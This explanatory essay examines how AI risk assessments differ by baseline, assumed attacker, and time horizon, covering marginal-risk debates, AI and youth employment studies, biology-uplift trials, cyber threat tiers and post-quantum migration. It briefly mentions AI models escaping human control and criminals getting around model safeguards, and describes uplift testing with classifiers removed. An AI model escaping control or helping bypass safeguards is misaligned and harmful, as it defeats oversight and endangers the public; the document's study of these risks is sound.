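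The argument applies even less well to accidents. If one company's chatbot gives harmful health advice, a second company that drops its own safeguards exposes a new set of users to the same risk. The risk of AI systems escaping human control also adds up across models. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping and a second, independent model has the same chance, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

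David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, objects to the concept more fundamentally. He imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that learning of another equally careless laboratory would not entitle its managers to carry on. He thinks AI developers should agree not to build systems with unacceptable risks, and that a marginal-risk standard normalizes their failure to do so. He also thinks the standard is easy to evade, because a developer can pass any marginal test by taking smaller steps. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total risk rises by about 10%.

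Krueger also argued that marginal risk cannot be very small when only three to ten companies develop the most advanced AI. One company's share should then be between a third and a tenth of the total risk. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too.

A reader replied with a counterexample in which each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and whichever builds one first has a 10% chance of having made it safe enough not to. The chance that at least one developer builds such an AI is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, so the chance of catastrophe is 99.2% × 0.9, or about 89.3%. With only two developers, it would be 96% × 0.9, or 86.4%. The third developer therefore adds about 2.9 percentage points, far less than a third of the total. Krueger conceded that his estimate was naive, because one developer may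 cause a disaster that another would have caused anyway.

However, the correction helps his broader case. Each of the three developers adds only 2.9 percentage points to the risk the other two would create. If all three assess their marginal risk correctly, their assessments add up to less than 9 points of an 89% risk, and no developer's assessment includes the rest. Williams and colleagues describe a legal version of this problem. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill even without working at that mine, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable.

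Another reply was that Krueger had misread the motives of people at safety-minded AI companies, who justify their work by the belief that their presence improves the odds of a good outcome, not by pointing to a small marginal risk. Krueger answered that he was attacking the concept's use in policy, not anyone's personal reasons. The belief that their presence helps is also a claim about marginal effects, since it holds that they reduce risk. To support it, a company would have to show that its participation makes other developers safer or displaces worse ones, which it cannot do by comparing test scores.

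Part of the disagreement comes from treating a developer's decision and a government's decision as the same. A developer controls only its own releases, while a government can make rules for every developer in its jurisdiction. In the three-developer example, one company's withdrawal would reduce the risk by 3 points, but a rule that stopped all three would remove all 89. A government that judges decisions by what they change therefore has a reason to consider the total risk.

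Governments already set fixed limits on risk in other industries. Koessler and colleagues report that UK nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a risk of death above one in 10,000 per year, and that limit doesn't loosen if another plant is more dangerous. But the national total can still grow as companies build more plants, and the same would be true of a limit on each AI model. A government also cannot recall model parameters that people have already downloaded, and its rules may not reach developers abroad. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let companies compare themselves with open models when they decide on security measures, but it is less clear whether they may do so for safety measures.

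### Jobs compared with what

The choice of baseline also matters for unintended harms. No one can observe the labor market of 2026 as it would have been without generative AI, so economists use workers or firms that AI has probably affected less as a comparison group.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations with those of the same age in the rest. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the first group and grew by about 10% in the second. Employment in the first group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the second (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable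 gap. Total employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

A gap of 19% and growth of 6% can both be true because young workers in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. The table applies the study's growth rates for young workers to an imaginary workforce of 10,000. The group sizes and the growth rate for older workers are assumptions.

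| Workers | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, more exposed occupations | 600 | 534 | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, less exposed occupations | 400 | 440 | +10% |
| Older | 9,000 | 9,630 | +7% |
| All | 10,000 | 10,604 | +6% |

If the young workers in the top row had kept pace with those in the second, there would be 660 of them. The shortfall is 126 jobs, or about 1% of the workforce. Only 66 of these are jobs that disappeared. The other 60 are jobs that would have been added if employment of young workers had grown as it did in less exposed occupations.

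The 126 may also overstate the loss, because AI can affect the comparison group too. Suppose that 30 of the 440 people in the second row would have found exposed jobs without AI, perhaps as programmers, but took other work instead. Without AI, 564 young people would then have been in exposed jobs and 410 in the rest, and the gap would have been about 8%. AI would have widened the gap to 19% by moving those 30 people, without reducing total employment.

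Changing the comparison also changes the result, even when the data stay the same. In the first version of their study, with data to July 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 13% relative decline after adjusting for events that affect a whole firm. Their current, simpler measure gives 15% for the same month. A later version, with data to September 2025, put the adjusted figure at 16%. The new 19% figure uses the simpler measure, so the gap grew from 15% to 19%, not from 16%.

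The researchers present these figures as descriptive. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it appeared before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. However, the decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, not in those where AI mostly assists them, which favors an AI explanation. Iscenko and Millet (2026), who criticized the earlier 16% estimate, accept that young people in these fields are struggling but think the argument that AI is the cause is flawed.

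In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where generative AI could most easily do or assist with the work than in other occupations. When they compared firms instead, they found no significant difference in total employment between intensive users of AI and other firms. The French press led with the first result. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations, and the headline of Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gave a figure of 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for young people.

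Fewer hires need not mean fewer employees, because people were also leaving their jobs less often. A firm that used to hire 100 people a year and lose 100 might now hire 80 and lose 80. Its headcount stays the same and its existing staff may notice nothing, but a graduate looking for a first job has a fifth fewer openings.

A comparison with the past can also mislead. Suppose that after ChatGPT appeared, hiring of young people fell by 10% in jobs exposed to AI and by 8% in jobs with little exposure. Someone who compared hiring only with the years before ChatGPT could attribute the whole 10% drop to AI. Someone who used the less exposed jobs as the baseline could attribute only about two percentage points to AI, and the rest would look like the result of a weak market for young workers in general.

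Neither the American study nor the French one gives AI's total effect on employment. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, June 2026) concluded that empirical studies could not yet determine this effect, because too little time had passed and firms' use of AI was still modest. A finance minister watching total employment has little reason to hurry on the present evidence, but an official responsible for helping graduates into work has more, because the American gap grew by four percentage points in eleven months.

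## Who is assumed to attempt harm

Anyone who assesses the risk of AI-assisted biological attacks or cyberattacks has to make an assumption about who would attempt one. Compared with a search engine, the same chatbot might give an untrained teenager no extra help but save a microbiologist a month of work. Estimates of the risk therefore depend on which of them the assessor has in mind. Economists who study AI and jobs don't have to make this kind of assumption, because an employer can stop hiring graduates without meaning them any harm.

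### Six attributes of an attacker

A threat actor is the person or group that an assessor assumes will attempt harm. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) proposes that before testing a model, AI developers describe this actor by six attributes, each with four or five levels.

| Attribute | What it covers | Lowest level | Highest level |
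|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skill with AI itself | Types prompts into an existing chatbot | Makes breakthroughs in what AI can do |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knowledge of biology, hacking or another relevant field | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organizational capacity | Size and structure of the group | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more |
| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and facilities already available | Whatever the public can get | Large, permanent facilities |
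| Financial capacity | Money to acquire more | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Time spent on the attack, including preparation | Under a day | Over six months |

The time horizon here is the attacker's, not the period over which an assessment counts harm. The levels combine into 12,500 profiles, though many are hardly plausible, such as an institution of a hundred people with less than $1,000. Zhang bases some of the levels on past attacks. For example, nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than about $50,000, while the September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars.

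The six attributes don't include intent because Zhang set out to describe what attackers can do. A risk estimate also needs intent, which determines how many people with a given profile would attempt an attack. That number could be zero even in a country where thousands of people are capable of one.

Zhang works through two examples. One is a radicalized researcher with graduate training in microbiology, who works alone for several months with access to a university laboratory and less than $1,000. The other is a criminal group of five who are good with AI, have at least $50,000 and want a quick payoff, but know little about their targets. The two need different tests, although an assessor in a hurry might call both "moderately capable". The researcher already knows the biology, so Zhang would test whether a model helps with planning, and would recruit participants with expertise. For the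 criminals, the better test is whether the model supplies the knowledge they lack.

### What developers specify

Zhang also collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve AI developers as of April 21, 2026. The descriptions cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Magic, a startup, gives one of the most detailed descriptions of an attacker. For cyberattacks, it assumes someone with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Amazon assumes a weapons developer who is "a non-subject matter expert". Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" without defining either level. Microsoft considers both people with a general scientific education and experts with doctorates.

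Four of the twelve companies give essentially no description of the attacker. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe one in either field, and xAI mentions terrorists at most. Anthropic describes several kinds of weapons developer but no cyberattacker. Zhang adds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published nothing of this kind, even though they can't withdraw a model after release. A company with a vague public policy may give its own testers something more specific, but outsiders can't check whether a test fits the attacker it is meant to represent.

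Companies define "novice" differently, and the difference can affect their test results. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, while G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, means an individual with only introductory biology experience. Suppose two companies test the same model for "novice uplift". One recruits people with no scientific training and gives them a weekend, and nobody succeeds with or without the model. The other recruits biology graduates and gives them three months, and their success rate rises from 10% to 25% with the model. The first company reports no uplift and the second reports 15 percentage points. Neither has made a mistake, but someone who reads only the headlines will think they disagree about the model.

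Assumptions about an attacker's money and patience have similar effects. Suppose a model produces a working attack in 2% of attempts, independently each time. An attacker who has the money and patience for five attempts has about a 10% chance of getting at least one working attack, while one who can make a hundred attempts has about an 87% chance. Zhang points out that developers who promise realistic tests often don't specify which of these attackers they mean.

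Other fields have had the same problem. Zhang cites research on six agencies that rate companies' environmental and social conduct. Their ratings correlated at between 0.38 and 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The agencies' different choices of what to rate accounted for 38% of the divergence. A shared list of attributes would let readers see when AI developers are worried about different attackers, though it wouldn't resolve those differences.

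### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that the research nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. Of the participants, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before learning their group.

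Participants worked alone on five tasks. Three of these, the "core" tasks, together model how a scientist would make a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a virus that cannot replicate on its own. The staff told participants what to produce, but participants had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked, and the scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the funders and had a representative on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

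Active Site gives the success rates for each task in its own summary:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling tiny volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks but slightly worse at completing all three core tasks (the last row), which the researchers had registered in advance as their main measure. Only nine people completed all three, four with AI and five without. If AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about 76% of the time. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, with 7.8% completing all three.

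The AI group's clearest advantage was in growing cells. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the internet group, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

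### What the null result leaves open

A null result means that the researchers could not distinguish the difference they saw from chance. It is evidence of no difference only if the trial was large enough to detect one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and experts and forecasters had also predicted higher rates than the trial produced. With so few successes, the researchers calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%.

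The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated 1.42 times as many successes with AI. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from about a quarter fewer successes to more than two and a half times as many. Under the model, the chance that AI helped is about 86%.

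The interval largely rules out that the chatbots of 2025 made novices five times as likely to succeed at such tasks, but people who feared a doubling still have reason to worry. It's also possible that the chatbots made novices perform worse, which is plausible when a chatbot gives confident wrong answers.

For the three core tasks together, the estimated improvement from the same model is 1.32-fold, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Suppose 1,000 similar novices attempted the core tasks and 66 succeeded with the internet alone. With AI as well, anywhere from about 46 to 155 might succeed. (The figure of 66 is itself uncertain, since it rests on five people.) This result will reassure an official who wants to know whether AI has transformed what novices can do, but it is much less informative for one who thinks even a few extra successes would be intolerable.

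The trial also represents only one unusual kind of attacker. In Zhang's terms, the participants had little knowledge and worked alone, but they had a laboratory that a real novice would struggle to assemble, with materials already bought. They also did the core tasks as separate exercises and never had to combine them into one project. Both differences would make the trial's success rates higher than those of a real attack. But the participants had only 156 hours and couldn't email an expert or ask a question on a forum, while a patient attacker could do both and keep going for a year. Nobody knows which of these differences matters more, or whether they change the advantage from AI as well as the overall chance of success.

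### The same question on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026; a different Zhang) gave 57 novices computer-based biology questions and programming tasks from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use several AI models, and others could use only the internet. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all similar to those in the Active Site trial.

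AI made a large difference here, raising accuracy from about 5% to over 17% after statistical adjustment, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times (interval 2.63 to 6.87) is higher because it is a ratio of odds, which are right answers divided by wrong ones. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert results. These experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the novices had not necessarily become better biologists.

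The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices were not making full use of them. The one exception to the overall result was a long virology exercise, in which the group with AI scored 53% and the group without it 58%, a difference the researchers regard as statistically insignificant. Both groups had received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, where AI might have helped.

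AI developers have run similar trials with trained biologists. In OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the stages of making a biological threat. With access to the model, the biologists' accuracy was 0.88 points higher on a ten-point scale and the students' was 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Anthropic later measured larger effects. Biologists with doctorates did nearly twice as well on a virus-reconstruction exercise when they could use Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. In a 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, experts with AI earned 64% of the available score and those with only the internet earned 37%, though no plan was fully workable.

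All of these developer trials ended with written answers, so they don't show how much of the gain would carry over to laboratory work. Anthropic's trials also used newer models than Active Site's, so the difference in results reflects the models as well as the participants.

### Missing skill or the wrong people

One explanation for the gap between results on the computer and in the laboratory is that tacit knowledge is still a barrier, although Brent and McKelvey think assessors overrate it. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory work is easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Participants with AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping them. If tacit knowledge is still a barrier, as this explanation holds, benchmark scores have made people more worried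 than they should be.

The trial's details complicate this explanation. Experts had expected growing cells to depend heavily on hands-on skill, yet more than half of the novices managed it without AI, and AI helped most with this task. The AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA, where the models frequently recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Those were errors of information, which developers can correct in later models without improving anyone's hands-on skill. Hong and colleagues themselves mention newer AI tools for biology that make fewer mistakes in sequence analysis.

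The participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph, although the models could analyze images and might have spotted a problem. But if that were the whole explanation, the heaviest users should have done better, and in the cell-growing task they didn't. So the trial supports a modest version of the claim about skill, that access to the models of 2025 was not enough to make most novices competent in eight weeks. It doesn't establish that AI cannot remove the remaining obstacle.

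A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory points the same way but is inconclusive. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to do a common three-day experiment with bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about a quarter of the time. While preparing the study, the researchers tried another version of ChatGPT, which told volunteers to press red buttons that the equipment didn't have.

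Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, since otherwise there is no room for improvement. Active Site's core tasks met that condition, but so few people in either group succeeded that only a very large effect would have stood out.

Other critics accept the result but think Active Site tested the wrong people. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science. US investigators concluded that a senior biodefense researcher carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. People like these know which questions to ask, can recognize a wrong answer, and may need help with only one or two steps. If experts can use a new capability years before novices can, policymakers who wait for novices to succeed will respond too late.

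The best reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would attempt a biological attack if they thought they could. That makes 300 potential attackers among 300 million people, but only 0.2 among 200,000 biologists with doctorates. The biologists would add more to the risk only if they were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed, which they might well be. If a novice's chance of success is 1 in 100,000 and an expert's is 1 in 10, the expected number of successes is 0.003 from the novices and 0.02 from the experts. But if AI raised the novice's chance to 1 in 1,000, the novices' total would rise to 0.3, fifteen times the experts' total.

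With these invented numbers, each side is partly right. Experts account for most of the risk today, and trials with experts would give the earlier warning, but a breakthrough for novices would change the risk more. The example assumes that biologists are as likely as anyone else to want to kill people. A modest difference in either direction would change how much of the risk comes from each group.

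A member of the trial team, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that the trial directly tested only one threat, a novice doing laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them. He wants researchers to begin piloting trials with experts now, but warns that these will be much harder because expert teams are difficult to recruit and there is no simple pass mark for research that nobody has done before. Even the novice trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year.

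### Cyberattackers by tier

Cybersecurity analysts have more experience describing attackers, and several of their assessments treat amateurs, criminals and states separately. In the nine cyber scenarios introduced earlier, Murray and colleagues grade attackers on RAND's "operational capacity" scale, which runs from OC1 to OC5. The last column of the table shows how their estimates of annual losses when attackers use AI from October 2025 differ from the baseline.

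| Tier | Typical attacker | Scenarios | Estimated losses with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | Phishing and email fraud | Largest rise of the nine |
| OC2 | A professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Data theft; breaking into networks to sell access | Higher in both |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates | Overloading websites; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms | Higher in the first two, lower for large firms |
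| OC4 | Leading cyber institutions, routine operations | Sabotage of small and of large infrastructure | Higher in both |
| OC5 | The same institutions, top-priority operations | Espionage | Lower |

Murray and colleagues found no consistent relationship between an attacker's tier and the increase in risk, so we can't conclude that AI helps amateurs most and the best attackers not at all. The table also can't isolate the effect of skill, because each tier has its own targets and methods. Comparing the amateur's phishing with the state's espionage, for example, changes the attacker, the victim and the attack at once.

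The scenarios that form natural pairs have the same attacker but targets of different sizes, so comparing them tests whether AI lets attackers take on larger victims. For ransomware it seemed not to, because the number of criminals attacking small firms rose while the number attacking large firms barely changed. For infrastructure, the estimates suggested that more attackers would choose large facilities, especially with more capable AI, but that successful attacks would increase less at large facilities than at small ones.

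The two decreases need particular caution. The human experts assessed only ransomware against small firms. For the other scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five different cybersecurity experts. These simulated experts suggested that AI tools would sometimes hinder highly skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline estimates, and this alone can lower an average. If an attack usually costs the victim $1 million but costs $50 million one time in ten, the average is $5.9 million. An estimator who leaves out the rare disaster will report $1 million, and the risk will seem to have fallen by more than 80% even though the typical attack costs the same.

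The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose analysts use classified intelligence as well as public sources, reached different conclusions about the most capable attackers. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), the analysts, who express their judgments on an official scale of likelihood, expected every kind of attacker to gain something over the next two years, but at different stages of an attack. Novices stood to gain most in phishing and similar deception, though "from low base". They would get no help in moving through a network once inside, and even highly capable states would get only minimal help with this.

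The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, extends this assessment. The analysts expect that, in the near term, only highly capable states will realize AI's full potential in advanced operations, because only they have the necessary money, training data and expertise. Most other groups will adapt commercial or open-source models. Skilled criminals will probably try to get around those models' safeguards and sell the resulting tools as a service. Novices, hackers for hire and politically motivated hackers can use such services to gather information and disrupt their targets, again starting from a low level of capability. The analysts consider fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely by 2027.

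The NCSC therefore sees the greatest potential for advanced attacks in the same group for which the SaferAI model shows a decrease. They differ partly because they considered different AI. Murray and colleagues estimated the effect of models at the level of late 2025, as measured by two public benchmarks, while the NCSC was looking ahead to 2027 and to states that can build their own systems. Both could be right about the AI they considered, but the SaferAI decrease depends too much on simulated experts and their narrow ranges to be good evidence against the NCSC.

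The market for criminal tools also makes any fixed set of tiers less reliable. A novice who rents a tool from a skilled criminal can attempt attacks that would not be expected from tests of unaided novices. For this reason, the NCSC expects the spread of AI tools to give more people the means to break into systems, even if the most advanced methods stay with a few states.

The likely attacker also affects how soon a defender needs to act. According to the NCSC, attackers already exploit newly disclosed software flaws within days, and AI will almost certainly shorten that time. A small business that is slow to install updates already faces this problem from ordinary criminals, while a power grid operator also has to consider states. The NCSC saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if their defenses did not keep up, and replacing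 old industrial equipment can take longer than that.

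## How far ahead the assessment looks

A power grid operator reading a cyber forecast that ends in 2027 has to distinguish three lengths of time: the forecast's time horizon, which is the period over which it counts harm; the lead time of a countermeasure, which is how long people need to put it in place; and the age of the evidence, which is how long ago the AI systems were tested. Assessors who differ on any one of these can disagree about urgency even if they agree on everything else.

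### How a yearly risk accumulates

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. The chance of getting through one year without it is 99%, and the chance of getting through ten years is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 90.4%. The chance of at least one disaster in the decade is therefore about 9.6%. For an annual probability *p* and a period of *n* years:

> chance of at least one event = 1 − (1 − p)^n

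If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, an insurer selling one-year policies would report a risk of 1%, and an engineer designing a dam to last a century would report 63%. Over a thousand years, a period some forecasters have been asked to consider, even an annual risk of 0.1% compounds to 63%.

The formula assumes that the risk stays the same every year. If it changes, the assessor has to multiply the separate chances of getting through each year, and the result can be very different:

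| Annual risk | Over 1 year | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| Starts at 1% and grows by half each year | 1% | 12.6% | 72.8% |
| Starts at 1% and halves each year | 1% | 1.9% | 2.0% |

Three assessors could agree completely about this year and still hold these three views of the decade. Someone who expects AI systems to keep improving faster than defenses will hold a view close to the second row. Someone who expects society to learn from early accidents will prefer the third, in which a longer horizon hardly changes the total.

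The formula also fails if the 1% reflects doubt about whether the harm is possible at all. An assessor might think there is a 90% chance that a certain attack can never work, and a 10% chance that it can, in which case it would succeed in one year out of ten on average. This year's risk is again 1%, but the risk over ten years is 6.5% rather than the 9.6% the formula gives, and it can never rise above 10% over any period. Each year without a successful attack is also slight evidence that the attack doesn't work.

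### Two warnings in one day

In December 2026, governments had to judge a risk whose timing mattered more than its current size. AI companies had privately told the US government about weaknesses in some of the public-key cryptography that protects the internet. This kind of cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, and a device check that a software update comes from its manufacturer.

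On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand a future quantum computer. The same day, the NSA, the White House cyber office (ONCD), and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) wrote that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use.

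Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery a day later. Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, said there was no immediate threat and that people should not worry about their bank accounts (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness. But he also said the agency's end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems was not optional, and the agency put "urgent action" in the headline of its own notice.

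On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They too wrote that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public, but they were moving up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

The NSA signed both the warning and the reassurance, and the two companies combined reassurance with urgency on a single page. Differences between organizations in temperament or access to secret information can't explain why the same organization made both statements.

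Some of the confusion in the press came from research Anthropic had published on November 30 about lattices, the mathematical structures behind the new standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's warning to that research. Whitehouse said that the new discovery concerned other algorithms, and Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the two were unrelated. The distinction matters because a weakness in the old standards is a reason to adopt the new ones sooner, whereas a weakness in the new standards would have been a reason to hesitate before adopting them.

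### Mosca's inequality

The statements fit together once lead times are taken into account. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today, store them, and read them when the code can be broken. The NSA says that adversaries are already doing this. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, pointed out that systems meant to keep data confidential for a long time therefore need to migrate earlier than others. The rule that bears his name, which *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) describes as a test of feasibility, is that protection comes too late if

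> X + Y > Z

where X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y is the number of years migration takes, and Z is the number of years until someone can break the code.

X and Y are added because an organization keeps producing sensitive data while it migrates. As *Post-Quantum Security* (2024) explains, data created at the end of the migration still needs its full period of secrecy. Here are two invented cases with the same Z:

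| | State secret | Short-lived data |
|---|---|---|
| Years the data must stay secret (X) | 10 | 0 |
| Years migration takes (Y) | 5 | 2 |
| X + Y | 15 | 2 |
| Years until someone can break the code (Z) | 12 | 12 |
| Result | 3 years late | 10 years to spare |

In the first case, a diplomatic cable sent next year must stay secret until year 11, and it will. A cable sent in year 4 must stay secret until year 14, but an eavesdropper who recorded it can read it in year 12. Everything the government sends between year 2 and year 5 will be exposed too soon. If it starts migrating a year later, it will expose four years of cables instead of three, and nothing it does afterward can make them secret again. The owner of the short-lived data could start a year later and lose nothing.

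So two officials can both be right about the same code on the same day. One says there is no immediate threat, because nobody will be able to break the code for 12 years. The other says the government must hurry, because of the harm that delay would cause.

Secrets can last much longer than ten years. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while he doesn't mind if someone eventually reads his Amazon purchase history. He concludes that his readers probably have a different threat model from the agency's.

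But ordinary people have long-lived secrets too. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) estimates that health records need to stay confidential for 25 to 50 years or more, and that migrating them takes two to five years. Even the lowest figures add up to 27 years. For national security, it estimates 25 to 75 years or more of secrecy and five to ten years or more for migration. A clinic with patients' psychiatric notes is therefore in a position more like the NSA's than like that of a shop taking card payments. The main reason for the clinic to worry less is that the typical eavesdropper of this kind is a state, which may have no interest in its patients.

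Digital signatures matter as well as secrecy. The NSA singles out the signatures that devices use to check their own software, because the algorithm is sometimes built into the hardware. No one needs to keep such a signature secret, so X is zero. But if a water utility buys a controller this year and can't update it for 20 years, Y is 20, and the right time to act is when the utility places the order. According to Otto, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027.

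### When nobody knows the date

The least certain number in the inequality is Z. People used to estimate it with quantum computers in mind, but a mathematical shortcut that works on ordinary computers would serve an attacker just as well, so Z depends on whichever arrives first. The companies and governments haven't named the affected algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the guesses of outsiders. One is from the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who infers that the discovery may be a non-quantum attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used family of codes.

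Suppose the news reduces Z from 12 years to 6. The owner of short-lived data still has four years to spare. The government in the first column is now nine years late. Cables it sent in the past four years, which migration can't protect, will now also become readable before their ten years are up. If Z falls to one year, even the short-lived data is at risk, since migrating it takes two. The reassurance to the public therefore depends on an estimate of Z that the public can't check.

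When the date is uncertain, the yes-or-no rule becomes a question of probability. *GAUGE* (2026) shows that the best policy is then to migrate once the probability of a break passes a threshold, and that any official deadline implies a view of that probability. If both organizations accept the same forecast, a 3% chance each year that someone breaks the code, the accumulation formula gives a rough chance of a break for each. It is about 37% within the 15 years that matter for the state secret and about 6% within the two years that matter for the short-lived data.

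An organization can't tell from the inequality whether hurrying is worth the risk. Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade, on the scale of the Year 2000 computer repairs but without their years of planning, could knock out important systems. He cites Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, who considers the matter a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. The head of the British agency likewise recommended a "measured approach" for most users. These cautions apply most to organizations with years to spare. An organization that is already late has to compare the risk of an outage with the secrets it loses each year. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) notes that complex infrastructure can take more than a decade to migrate.

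### How quickly evidence goes out of date

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST on October 27, 2026, set out a timetable for retiring quantum-vulnerable cryptography. The older methods would be disallowed after 2035, with federal milestones in 2030 for agreeing on keys and in 2031 for signatures, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Five weeks after the report came out, NIST (2026) called it "both prudent and urgent" to re-evaluate its projections, and according to Soghoian it promised a more aggressive timetable soon. Anyone who cited the October report in December was therefore citing a timetable that NIST had already begun to revise.

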